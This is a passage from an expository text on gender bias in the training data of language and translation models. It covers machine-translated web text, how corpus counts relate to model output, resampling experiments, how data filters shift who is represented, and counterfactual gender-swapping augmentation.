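Developers don't routinely disclose such counts. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, they usually disclose when data collection stopped, the number of tokens or the main sources. None of these shows how often women appear. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also keep their data private. Outsiders can audit the full corpus only for the rare models with public training data, such as the OLMo family from the Allen Institute for AI.

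### Machine-translated pages in new corpora

A corpus may also contain the output of earlier translation systems. For example, a company might translate its website automatically with a system that turns every English "doctor" into the masculine "Arzt". If a web crawler later collects the German page, a developer may train on it as if a German speaker had written it.

The effect depends on how much of the text is machine-translated. Suppose human writers use the masculine form for 75% of doctors and machine-translated pages use it for all of them. If those pages supply 30% of the mentions, the masculine share of the new corpus is 82.5% (0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 100). A system trained on that corpus would be more likely than the previous system to choose "Arzt", the German masculine form.

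Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) give the broadest estimate of how much of the web's text is machine translated, in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They collected 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one translation elsewhere on the web, and found that 57.1% belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. Sentences that appeared in more languages had worse translations, with an automatic quality score falling from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. This suggests that machines produced most of the widely translated text.

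The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. In the underlying crawls, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any known translation. Those figures include originals and human translations, so the machine-translated share that the method could detect was lower. Sentences in the ten languages with the least text appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 for the ten with the most, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in less common languages. Their data end in February 2020, before chatbots made automatic translation even easier.

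In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a pretraining corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language-identification program and checked hundreds of sites by hand. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, another 21.9% were in Hebrew, and only 42.2% came from established Yiddish sources. A word count on this collection would therefore be weak evidence of how Yiddish speakers write.

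Machine-translated pages are difficult to filter out. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one type of text or one translation system often fail on others, particularly in languages with little data. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the number of languages in which a sentence appears as a warning sign, which avoids judging the wording. Neither they nor Katz and colleagues counted gendered words, so the contribution of these pages to gender bias is inferred from their number and from the known behavior of translation systems.

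Some developers now deliberately add machine-translated text to their training data, as in *MultiSynt/MT*. Where the English left someone's gender open, the translation system may have had to choose a gendered form in the other language. *MultiSynt/MT* links each translation to its English source, so an auditor could find those choices, which is rarely possible with pages from the open web.

### Whether counts predict behaviour

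Corpus counts are useful only if they indicate what a model will do. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens, and OLMo 7B, a model trained on most of it. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. They then had OLMo 7B and two post-trained versions of it continue openings such as "On a typical day, the …", with each occupation filled in, which produced more than three million texts.

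Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words in Dolma. The strongest case was "homemaker", at 84.8%. To compare data and output, the researchers measured how far each occupation was from an even split:

|P(feminine | occupation) − 0.5|

The average score was 0.25 in the data (a 75:25 split) and 0.35 in the base model's output (85:15). The score was higher in the output than in the data for 21 of 22 job sectors. In construction it rose from 0.37 to 0.43, as the female share fell from about 13% to 7%. Occupations with few women in the data also tended to have few in the output.

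Software that always picks the likelier word cannot fully explain this amplification, because the results barely changed across four settings, one of which drew words at random according to the model's own probabilities. The measurement may account for part of the increase, though, because the researchers kept only output texts in which all gendered words had the same gender. If every text mentioned two unrelated people and 25% of all mentions were female, 6.25% of texts would mention two women and 56.25% would mention two men, so women would have only 10% of the texts that remained. Most continuations probably focus on one person, which would make the distortion smaller, but the scores could still overstate the amplification.

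Counts of gendered terms were a poor guide to how the post-trained versions portrayed gender. Of the gendered terms in the instruction data for OLMo 7B, 61% were male and 39% female, yet the version trained on that data portrayed women more often than the base model did. A further version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, over-represented women in most occupations. Male terms were more common in both sets of answers, but the imbalance was smaller in the preferred set (12.8%) than in the rejected set (20.4%). Training on such pairs rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, so data with a male majority can still lead a model to portray women more often.

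Gadhia and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OLMo 3, a newer model. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones in its instruction data, but most mentions of the 15 occupations they studied were male. Training on these data multiplied the odds that the model would make a character female by 2.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. The researchers concluded that neither count could explain a change of that size.

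Translation systems can also depart from the gender counts in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. A speaker who says "I have become a student" needs "diventata" in Italian if she is a woman and "diventato" if he is a man, and the only clue is the voice. The researchers chose systems trained on a single public dataset so they could count how often each form occurred in it. On average, about 70% of the occurrences were masculine.

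Their more accurate system often produced the form that was less common in training, as it did in 87.8% of its feminine choices in Spanish. That figure is high partly because nearly all the words were more common in the masculine. Regrouping the published counts by each word's more common form gives a fairer comparison.

| Target language | Feminine outputs for words more common in the masculine | Feminine outputs for words more common in the feminine |
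|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 394 (44%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |
| French | 130 of 317 (41%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Italian | 140 of 332 (42%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The system had learned to use the voice and did not simply copy the more common form of each word. Copying would have produced 0 percent in the middle column and 100 percent in the last, but which form was more common made a difference of 6 to 17 points. The groups in the last column are small.

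The overall masculine majority in the training data still affected the system. When Conti and colleagues removed the audio, the system gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, depending on the language, which is higher than their share of the training data. For example, "diventato" made up 57% of the uses of "diventato" and "diventata" in training, but the system gave it a probability of 85% without audio. With one woman's voice restored, the system gave "diventata" 99%. In written text, a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence can indicate gender as the voice did here. Word counts may therefore be more informative about sentences with no clue to gender than about those whose source states it.

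Even a close match between counts and output, as in Dolma and the base version of OLMo, doesn't prove that changing the counts would change the output by the same amount. To test this, researchers have to alter the training text and train a model on it.

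## Balancing a corpus by deleting or repeating sentences

The simplest way to alter training text is to change how often its sentences appear. Downsampling deletes sentences until masculine and feminine words are equally common, and upsampling repeats sentences until they are. Neither method requires new text, so a program can apply either one to millions of sentence pairs. Researchers surveyed the English–German corpus in which "Arzt" outnumbers "Ärztin" by 38 to 1, and tried both methods on all 17.2 million pairs. Every system they trained on the altered text translated worse than the original, and downsampling made the masculine default much stronger.

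### The two procedures on ten sentence pairs

Both procedures start from a list of 104 English word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "husband" and "wife". The program checks only the English side, where few words mark gender.

Downsampling takes three steps:

1. Count the masculine and feminine people in each English sentence.
2. Keep the sentence pair if the two numbers are equal, including when both are zero.
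3. Delete every other pair.

Upsampling takes four:

1. Put every pair into the new corpus once.
2. Compute the skew, which is the total number of masculine people minus the total number of feminine people.
3. Go through the unbalanced pairs again, adding another copy of a pair whenever that brings the skew closer to zero.
4. Stop when the skew reaches zero.

The table applies both to an invented corpus.

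| Pair | English | German | Masculine / feminine | Copies after downsampling | Copies after upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He is a doctor. | Er ist Arzt. | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | He repaired the car. | Er reparierte das Auto. | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | He called my son. | Er rief meinen Sohn an. | 2 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | He met the minister. | Er traf den Minister. | 1 / 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | She is a nurse. | Sie ist Krankenschwester. | 0 / 1 | 0 | 3 |
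| 6 | She is a doctor. | Sie ist Ärztin. | 0 / 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | He thanked my wife. | Er dankte meiner Frau. | 1 / 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Engineers say the bridge is safe. | Ingenieure sagen, die Brücke sei sicher. | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | The doctor was late. | Der Arzt kam zu spät. | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | The train is full. | Der Zug ist voll. | 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 |

The corpus starts with six masculine references to people and three feminine ones, a skew of +3. Downsampling leaves four pairs, whose English side mentions one man and one woman. But the German job words go from four masculine and two feminine to two masculine and no feminine. Downsampling removes "Ärztin" and "Krankenschwester" but keeps "Ingenieure" and one "Arzt", because their English counterparts contain no word from the list.

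Upsampling skips pairs 1 to 4 because another copy of any of them would increase the skew. A second copy of pair 5 lowers the skew to +2, and a second copy of pair 6 lowers it to +1. In the next round, a third copy of pair 5 brings it to zero. The new corpus has 13 pairs with six masculine and six feminine people, but it still contains only one distinct sentence about a female nurse and one about a female doctor.

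The program needs fewer copies if it starts with the sentences that mention the most women, but each copy is more lopsided. Starting with the sentences closest to balance requires far more copies. The researchers chose a random order as a compromise.

### Three systems trained from scratch

They then trained a baseline system on the unaltered corpus and one system on each of three altered versions. The third version added gender-swapped copies of the gendered sentences to the original pairs, and the baseline system translated these copies into German. All four systems used the same six-layer Transformer design. The baseline trained for 300,000 steps, and the others trained for a number of steps proportional to the size of their corpus. The researchers measured BLEU on about 3,000 pairs of news sentences and tested gender on WinoMT, computing ΔS from accuracy.

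| Training corpus | Sentence pairs (millions) | BLEU | Accuracy (%) | Masculine outputs per feminine one | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 17.2 | 42.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Downsampled | 15.5 | 38.2 | 47.9 | 7.1 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Upsampled | 18.1 | 40.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| With gender-swapped copies | 18.6 | 41.1 | 59.1 | 3.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

Downsampling lowered BLEU by 4.5 points and reduced accuracy to 47.9%, barely above the 47% that a system would get by translating everybody as masculine. The swapped copies lowered BLEU the least, by 1.6 points, but accuracy fell by a point and the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs did not change.

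Only upsampling improved accuracy. Accuracy rose 3.2% and BLEU fell 5.4%, both in relative terms. The system got about 74 more of the 3,888 test sentences right, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. Chance could account for part of that gain, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

This is one experiment on one language pair, and few others resemble it. Of the 51 papers proposing a remedy in the review by Savoldi and colleagues, only ten involve dedicated training. A cleverer resampling method might work better, but the text itself caused these failures, and larger corpora of the same kind would have the same problems.

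### Why balanced English did not produce balanced German

The downsampled corpus was balanced only in English. An English sentence such as "Engineers say the bridge is safe" passes the test because it doesn't explicitly mention men or women, but its usual German translation contains the masculine plural "Ingenieure". The corpus has many such sentences, and the procedure keeps all of them.

Downsampling also deletes nearly all the sentences that could counteract gender bias. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* reports that in a slightly larger version of the same corpus, 2.1 million of 17.5 million sentence pairs contain a gendered word from the list. Downsampling removed 1.7 million pairs, which is only a tenth of the corpus but about four-fifths of its gendered sentences, including every sentence whose only gendered word was "she". Those are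 the sentences in which a German translator had a clear reason to write "Ärztin" (female doctor). A system that has rarely seen the word will rarely produce it, even when the source calls for it.

The same deletion may explain much of the fall in BLEU. News stories often mention particular men and women, and the remaining training data contained few such sentences. The researchers did not train a system after removing 1.7 million pairs at random, so the effect of having less text overall is unknown.

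Upsampling keeps the rare feminine forms, which is probably why it did better. Its weakness is that it repeats the same sentences. In the 2.1 million gendered pairs, sentences with masculine words outnumber those with feminine words by 2.4 to 1, or roughly 1.5 million to 0.6 million, ignoring sentences with both. Closing that gap takes about 0.9 million extra copies, which matches the growth of the corpus from 17.2 to 18.1 million pairs. On average, training used each feminine sentence about two and a half times as often as before.

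A system trained too often on the same sentences starts to memorize their wording instead of learning patterns it can apply elsewhere, a problem known as overfitting. If the original text mentions female nurses more often than female doctors, repeating sentences also adds more mentions of female nurses than of female doctors, which would explain why ΔS rose from 13.4 to 17.5 while the gap between men and women narrowed.

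Equal word counts are not enough to remove gender bias. The same paper describes an English–Spanish system trained on 10 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents, in which masculine sentences outnumbered feminine ones by only 1.1 to 1 without any resampling. Resampling aims for roughly this balance, but the system still produced more than six masculine forms for every feminine one on WinoMT and got 49.6% of the sentences right. Much of the apparent balance came from phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women", which raise the feminine count without showing how to translate "engineer" when the engineer is a woman.

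### Why ΔS looks good when nearly everyone becomes a man

The downsampled system has the best ΔS of the four systems, at 8.0 (closest to zero), but it is the worst on every other measure. This is because ΔS compares stereotypical with non-stereotypical cases, and men make up about half of each group.

Suppose a system gets every man right, recognises a share f of the women in stereotypical jobs, and recognises a share g of the women in non-stereotypical jobs. If both groups are exactly half men, then

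ΔS = (1 + f)/2 − (1 + g)/2 = (f − g)/2

If a system rarely uses feminine forms, f and g are both small, so the difference between them is small too. The table compares two invented systems.

| | Female nurses recognised (f) | Female doctors recognised (g) | Overall accuracy | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | 4% | 56% | 8 |
| System B | 90% | 63% | 88% | 13.5 |

System A is five times as likely to recognise a female nurse as a female doctor, while System B is 1.4 times as likely. System A is therefore more stereotyped in relative terms, and it is also far less accurate, but it has the better ΔS.

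The English–Spanish system, for example, had a nearly perfect ΔS of 2.0 because it translated nearly everyone as a man. Further training on the sentences in its corpus that contained gendered words raised accuracy to 53.0% and lowered ΔG from 36.7 to 24.3. But ΔS rose to 10.8, because the system had begun translating more women as women, mainly those in stereotypical jobs. A low ΔS is a good sign only if the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs is also close to 1:1.

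### Balancing every occupation at once

Balancing within each occupation would avoid the United Nations problem, but it would require much more deletion or repetition. "Arzt" outnumbers "Ärztin" 38 to 1, so equalising them by deletion would discard 37 of every 39 mentions, and doing it by repetition would mean showing the system each "Ärztin" sentence 38 times.

*OCCGEN*, by Costa-jussà, Basta and colleagues, describes a program that makes this kind of selection from real text. The program takes people's genders and occupations from Wikidata, a public database, and collects their Wikipedia biographies in the chosen languages. It matches sentences that are translations of each other, then keeps equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of sentences about them, within each occupation. If an occupation has four women with five sentences in total and seven men with ten, the program keeps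 four women and four men, with five sentences about each gender. It drops occupations in which only one gender appears.

Men outnumbered women by about three to one in every language Costa-jussà and colleagues examined, so balancing could keep at most half of the people. Matching sentences across languages shrank the data further. They used the program to make test sets, which need little text, but a training corpus needs millions of sentence pairs, most of which are not from biographies.

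The number of conditions grows quickly when a developer wants to balance other attributes as well. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, studied this for models that learn to match pictures with captions. Their method gives each training example a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 if the example shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let π be the target share of women, and let y be 1 if the example involves a particular occupation. The weights must satisfy

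|average of q(s − π)| ≤ ε

|average of q(s − π)y| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The first condition sets the share of women overall and the second sets it within the occupation. Two genders and 220 occupations give 2 × 221 = 442 conditions. Adding ten skin tones raises the total to 12 × 221 = 2,652.

Choosing which examples to keep, with every q either 0 or 1, is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Fractional weights make the problem manageable, but some sets of conditions are impossible to satisfy together. The researchers saw signs of this when they also tried to separate gender from related objects such as computers and briefcases. The extra conditions made the models less likely to lean towards one gender in unrelated pictures, but they weakened the separation of gender from occupation.

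### Where balancing worked

Balancing reduced bias in these picture models. In one comparison, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained the same model design on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. They showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the gap between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test rose from 77.0% to 77.5%.

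The remaining bias is large, since a gap of 29.9 points means choosing one gender 65% of the time and the other 35%. Balancing also had a less favourable effect on quality in their earlier experiments, which used an older design and less carefully filtered data. It improved image classification but made the models worse at matching pictures to captions, because it had removed many pictures of people.

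The picture method discarded about 10% of the examples, the same share that downsampling removed from the translation corpus, so the amount of deleted data cannot explain why one succeeded and the other failed. A more likely reason is that the picture method looked for gender and occupation in both the image and the caption, while the translation method ignored the German side. The picture method also let unbalanced examples stay as long as others offset them.

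The researchers also switched some models between balanced and unbalanced data partway through training. A model's general preference for one gender depended mostly on the data it was trained on last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, while its links between gender and occupation depended on the total time it was trained on balanced data. They therefore recommend balancing from the beginning, which is expensive for a developer who already has a trained model.

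Google DeepMind has since applied the technique on a larger scale, to 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). In a mid-sized model, the tendency to associate unrelated objects with one gender fell from 35.5% in the previous version to 7.3% in the new one. Balancing may explain only part of the drop, because the new version also had different training objectives and a different mix of languages. Still, the result shows that this kind of selection is practical for billions of examples.

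### What carries over to language-model corpora

Pretraining text is harder to resample than sentence pairs because developers normally keep or discard whole documents. Meta's pronoun counts for Llama 2 give a lower bound on how much text the strict rule used in the translation experiment would delete. Among the English documents with pronouns, the share containing "he" exceeded the share containing "she" by 22 percentage points, so at least 22% of them contained "he" but not "she". A rule that kept only documents with equal numbers of "he" and "she" would therefore delete at least 17% of all the English documents, and many others in which the numbers were unequal.

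Repeating documents avoids that loss but uses computing power on text the model has already seen. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite evidence that an example seen twice is about as useful as a new one while a model is still improving. That is reassuring for mild imbalances, but it provides little evidence about repeating a document dozens of times.

Developers also delete large amounts of pretraining text for reasons unrelated to gender balance, and this changes who appears in the remaining text. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven common filters on samples of English web pages from August 2024 in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). They identified named people and looked up their gender in a database of 10.8 million people, then counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table combines their figures for people of Western and post-colonial origin.

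| Filter | Mentions of men removed (%) | Mentions of women removed (%) | Women's share of remaining mentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5 |
| List of obscene words, used for the C4 corpus | 2.2 | 4.0 | 21.2 |
| Toxicity classifier, used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.3 | 33.2 | 24.7 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful content systematically make women's under-representation worse. The word list removed women at nearly twice the rate of men, but it removed so little text that women's share fell by only 0.3 points. The quality filters, which compare each page with text that developers consider good, removed far more text and raised women's share. These figures cover only people well known enough to be in the database, so they could miss different effects on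 unnamed women.

Which mentions of women are removed may matter more than how many. Among Western women, the harmful-content filters removed pornographic actors most often, although this was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Deleting such text lowers the count of women but might also weaken sexualised associations that word counts don't measure. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the C4 word list also removes a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language. A developer who corrected only the gender balance afterwards would not restore that text.

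Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested how deleting and repeating sentences affects small language models trained on about 100 million words. One training run took just over 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard model from 2018, so they could run the control experiments that the translation study lacked. They measured bias by how often a model scored a stereotyped sentence above an alternative, and performance by tests of grammar and basic knowledge.

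Deleting every sentence that a classifier had marked as toxic or hateful, 3.39% of the corpus, reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of other sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the content of the deleted sentences mattered. The bias score also covers stereotypes about race and religion, so it does not isolate the effect on gender.

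Trhlik and colleagues tested repetition by comparing two corpora, both about 59% larger than the original. One contained extra copies of randomly chosen sentences, and the other contained copies of the gendered sentences with the genders swapped. Random repetition lowered performance and reduced bias only a little. The swapped copies lowered performance by a similar amount at first, but with longer training the model performed nearly as well as one trained on the original corpus, and its bias stayed clearly lower.

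## Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences

Counterfactual data augmentation copies existing sentences and swaps the gender of the people in them, so that "He is a doctor" also yields "She is a doctor". This supplies examples of female doctors, which repeating a sentence about a female nurse would not. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They found that a model's gender bias grew during ordinary training as its prediction errors fell, and that adding swapped copies counteracted this.

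### Swapping a sentence in English

The method has four steps:

1. Find the words that indicate gender, usually with a list of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother".
2. Replace each of these words with its counterpart.
3. Repair any other words that no longer fit.
4. Add the new sentence to the corpus, or put it in place of the original.

Swapping gender in English sentences requires few grammatical repairs, but "her" can become either "him" or "his". In "The noise annoyed her and woke her neighbours", the first "her" should become "him" and the second "his". A program that replaces both with the same word will make an error, such as "woke him neighbours". Software that labels parts of speech can usually tell the two uses apart.

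The choice in the last step determines how balanced the corpus becomes. The table shows the options for a corpus with 750 sentences about men and 250 about women.

| What the program does | Masculine | Feminine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Adds a swapped copy of every sentence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Replaces a random half of the sentences | about 500 | about 500 | 1,000 |
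| Replaces every sentence | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

*FairLangProc* (2025), a paper on a software package for reducing bias, calls the method two-sided if it keeps the original sentences and one-sided if it deletes them. Deleting all of them only reverses the imbalance. Random replacement, or counterfactual data substitution, balances the corpus without enlarging it but removes half of the original sentences. Stańczak and Augenstein note that adding copies essentially doubles the training data. The increase is smaller when few sentences mention gender, as in the English–German corpus, which grew by only 8%.

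Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) were, to their knowledge, the first to use gender swapping to reduce bias. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* describes their work on software that determines whom a pronoun refers to. In the software's training corpus, over 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" were male. Crowd workers rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and the researchers extracted swapping rules from the changes. The researchers also replaced names with codes such as "E1", then trained the software on the original and swapped text together.

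Their test, WinoBias, later became one of the two sources of WinoMT. On its harder sentences, a neural system had an F1 score of 74.9 when the correct answer fitted a job stereotype and 47.7 when it did not. After the researchers added swapped copies, removed names and used less biased numerical representations of words, the scores were 62.4 and 60.3. The average stayed at 61.3, so the system became less stereotyped but no more accurate. Much of this reduction in bias came from the copies, which narrowed the gap from 21.3 to 5.9 points in a development test without names, before the researchers changed the word representations.

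### When other words have to agree

Swapping single words fails in languages where articles and adjectives agree with the noun in gender. The Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means "The German engineer is very skilled". Changing only the noun gives "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto", in which a feminine noun has a masculine article and two masculine adjectives. The correct version, "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", changes four of the six words.

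Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a program for this:

1. It works out which words depend on which, and labels each with its base form, part of speech and gender.
2. It changes the label of one noun, here "ingeniero", to feminine.
3. A statistical model finds the most probable labels for the remaining words.
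4. A second model produces the word form that each new label requires, such as "experta" for "experto".

In the third step, the model gives every possible set of labels a score:

score = ∏ φ(label of a word) × ∏ ψ(labels of two linked words)

The factor ψ is high when the labels of two linked words agree as the language requires, for instance when a noun and its adjective are both feminine. The factor φ is greater than 1 if a word keeps its original label and equals 1 otherwise. The model therefore keeps a word's original label unless changing it improves agreement enough to outweigh the lower φ.

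Native speakers prepared correct versions of 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences for comparison. Excluding the noun the researchers had chosen to change, the program produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. But it changed only 74% of the words whose gender had to change in Spanish, and 62% in Hebrew. If the misses were independent, a Spanish sentence with three such words would have all three changed only about 40% of the time (0.74³).

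The copies still reduced stereotyping. Zmigrod and colleagues trained small language models for Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian on a million Wikipedia sentences, with and without copies. They measured stereotyping by the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) and "La ingeniera buena" (the good female engineer), which is zero when both are equally likely. Adding copies lowered the log ratio for this pair from 3.7 to 2.0. Across all the words, stereotyping fell by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. When the copies changed only the gendered words, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct masculine phrase.

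The program changes one noun at a time and doesn't identify which nouns refer to the same person. In "Él es un ingeniero y escritor" (He is an engineer and a writer), it may make the engineer a woman and leave the writer a man. When a sentence had several nouns for people, the researchers generated every combination of genders, so a sentence with five such nouns has 32 versions. All 32 make sense only if each noun refers to a different person.

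### Keeping two languages in step

In a parallel corpus, the program has to change both sentences in a pair, and the results still have to match.

| Side changed | English | German | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The doctor finished his work. | Der Arzt beendete seine Arbeit. | Correct example |
| English only | The doctor finished her work. | Der Arzt beendete seine Arbeit. | Rewards translating a woman as a man |
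| German only | The doctor finished his work. | Die Ärztin beendete ihre Arbeit. | Rewards translating a man as a woman |
| Both | The doctor finished her work. | Die Ärztin beendete ihre Arbeit. | Correct example |

Sentences such as "The doctor was late" are an exception because only the German needs to change. Both "Der Arzt kam zu spät" and "Die Ärztin kam zu spät" are correct translations. A program that searches only the English side misses these sentences, as the resampling program did.

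Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, applied the method to three large translation systems at Microsoft. Because they considered retraining uneconomical, they fine-tuned the finished systems on a small number of swapped pairs. They made these pairs from English sentences in the original training corpora, using at most ten sentences for each job title. Each sentence had up to 20 words, with exactly one gendered pronoun, one job title and no names.

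The researchers used a simple rule to swap the pronoun in each English sentence. For the matching sentence in the other language, they used the program from Zmigrod and colleagues, but it often left the job title unchanged, so they added a dictionary of job titles and articles. They kept each original pair alongside its swapped copy so that men and women appeared in identical contexts.

| | Spanish | French | Italian |
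|---|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs (millions) | 76.9 | 134.7 | 35.1 |
| Pairs in the gender-balanced set | 413 | 1,019 | 1,041 |
| WinoMT accuracy before and after (%) | 55.8 → 77.2 | 53.5 → 70.6 | 41.2 → 57.3 |
| ΔG before and after | 18.3 → −4.4 | 10.3 → −7.6 | 32.2 → 4.4 |
| ΔS before and after | 17.9 → 16.9 | 30.8 → 22.0 | 16.9 → 8.2 |
| BLEU on the newest test set | 41.3 → 41.3 | 40.2 → 40.1 | 37.0 → 36.8 |

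Accuracy rose by 16 to 21 points with almost no loss of quality. Adding a few hundred random training pairs and 388 handwritten ones raised it further, to 78.8% in Spanish, 75.1% in French and 60.2% in Italian. However, the Spanish system barely became less stereotyped, with ΔS falling by only one point. The experiment also provides little evidence about swapping on a large scale, because the balanced sets contained less than one pair for every 30,000 in the original corpora. The sets' strict selection rules also excluded most of the sentences that are hard to swap.

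Even this small set contained errors that affected the systems. One English sentence, "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", became "She didn't wait around …". In the French version, the program made the reporter a woman but left "il" (he) unchanged. After fine-tuning on such pairs, the French system often translated "she" as "il", which it had not done before. It did not make the opposite mistake, probably because "he" was about three times as common as "she" in the selected sentences, so most of the faulty pairs matched "she" with "il".

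The accuracy figures also miss some errors. When the systems translated "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", they often made both people women. WinoMT counts this as correct because it checks only the driver's gender. Naik and colleagues suggest that the systems may have learned to give everyone the gender of whichever pronoun is present, instead of working out whom it refers to.

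### A rewriter trained on human examples

A person rewriting a passage can change every reference to one character. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a model to imitate this. Over five months, 524 crowd workers produced PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 passages, each paired with a rewrite. One worker marked the words that revealed a person's gender, race or age, a second labelled the group each word referred to, and a third rewrote the passage for a different group. About 70% of the rewrites changed gender, including some from "he" or "she" to "they".

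The rewriter has 406 million parameters. It takes a passage, one word in it and a target such as "man", and rewrites the passage to match the target. Training took about four hours on eight graphics processors. Its output had a BLEU score of 86.7 against human rewrites, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based programs. One of those programs turned "kiss her friends cheek" into "kiss him friends cheek", while the rewriter correctly wrote "his".

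Qian and colleagues then ran the rewriter on the 160 gigabytes of text used to train RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In each stretch of 256 tokens, a program chose one word and a new target at random, and the rewritten text replaced the original. They trained FairBERTa, a model of the same design as RoBERTa, on the resulting data. Training took about three days on 256 processors. They also trained versions of both models on a 16-gigabyte subset.

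| | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (%; lower is better) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (%; 50 is ideal) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Average on six language tasks | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

HolisticBias measures how often a model treats two descriptions of people significantly differently. CrowS-Pairs measures how often it gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a less stereotyped one. FairBERTa did better on both and lost no general ability. The HolisticBias score fell by 45% with the smaller corpus and 12% with the larger one, but the CrowS-Pairs score improved more with the larger corpus. The comparison using the larger corpus is less exact because the researchers used the published RoBERTa instead of training their own. Results on other attributes were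 mixed, and the larger FairBERTa did worse than RoBERTa on the HolisticBias test for age.

Rewriting this much text takes a lot of computation. At about four characters per token, 160 gigabytes is 40 billion tokens, or about 156 million passages. Dolma, with three trillion tokens, would have nearly 12 billion passages. The researchers rejected an alternative rewriter that performed slightly better on some measures because it was 16 times slower.

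The extra computation matters less for large models, however. By a common rule of thumb, generating text takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Rewriting a corpus with a 406-million-parameter model would therefore take about 2% of the calculations needed to train a seven-billion-parameter model on it, although generation uses processors less efficiently. For a developer of large models, the quality of the rewrites is probably a bigger obstacle than the computation.

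### Letting a larger model rewrite the copies

Training on crudely swapped sentences can make a model worse at ordinary language, because the copies are less varied and natural than the text it learned from. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a method called Context-CDA. It first swaps gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context.

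A filter removes sentences that are likely to produce high uncertainty in the smaller model, the one to be corrected. The filter samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those with the same meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group. Uncertainty is high if the probability is spread over many meanings. The researchers dropped the most uncertain 30% and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest.

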